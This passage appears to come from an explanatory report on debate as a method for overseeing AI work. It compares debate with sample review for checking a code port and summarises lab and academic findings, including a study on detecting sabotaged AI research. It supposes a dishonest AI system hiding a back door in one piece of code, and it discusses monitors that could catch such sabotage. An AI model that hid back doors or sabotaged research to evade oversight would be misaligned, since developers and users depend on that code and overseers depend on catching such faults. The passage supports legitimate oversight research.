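With the smaller budget, the company can learn whether errors are common, but nearly all of them stay in place. If it finds errors in the sample, it still has to find the rest or send the whole port back. If a dishonest AI system hid a single back door in one piece, the sample would miss it 91% of the time.

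Debate's advantage depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If the engineer has to trace a flaw through several other files and needs half an hour per verdict, debate saves no time over reading the piece. If debates find only a quarter of the errors, the company needs to run about 1,840 debates. Together with the follow-up reading, they take 355 hours, which is longer than engineers would need to read 612 pieces.

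None of the four methods reliably finds errors that arise when separate pieces interact. For a code port, software can find some of these errors by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. A port is therefore easier to check than a research agent's conclusions, which usually have no old version to compare with.

A full review may also be the wrong comparison, because engineers may no longer read most of the code. Where they don't, 119 hours of debate would add work rather than save it. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code was growing while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

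### What laboratories have reported

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out two lines of defence, and debate could play a part in both. Developers first try to train a model with the right goals, and debate is the paper's main example of how they could judge answers that people can't evaluate alone. They then limit the damage a badly trained model could do, through monitoring and restricted access, and debate could serve as the expensive monitor for difficult cases. The paper describes this approach as a research agenda and a roadmap rather than a solution.

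Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. A laboratory could be using one without disclosing it, because companies keep much of their training secret. But outsiders can't point to a released model and say that debate made it safer.

The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest, but it was a research study on mathematics problems. They mention that debate, besides lengthening training, makes the software more complex and reinforcement learning harder in general. They don't know whether the benefits will extend to tasks without checkable answers, which they consider the most critical open question.

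Some alternatives to debate have even less evidence to support them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and market making as oversight methods that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

The newest test, which is on detecting sabotaged AI research, is close to the purpose of the safety case sketch. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (2026), Yudelson, Oza and colleagues report early results from this ongoing work, in which debate gave an AI judge little or no advantage over working alone.
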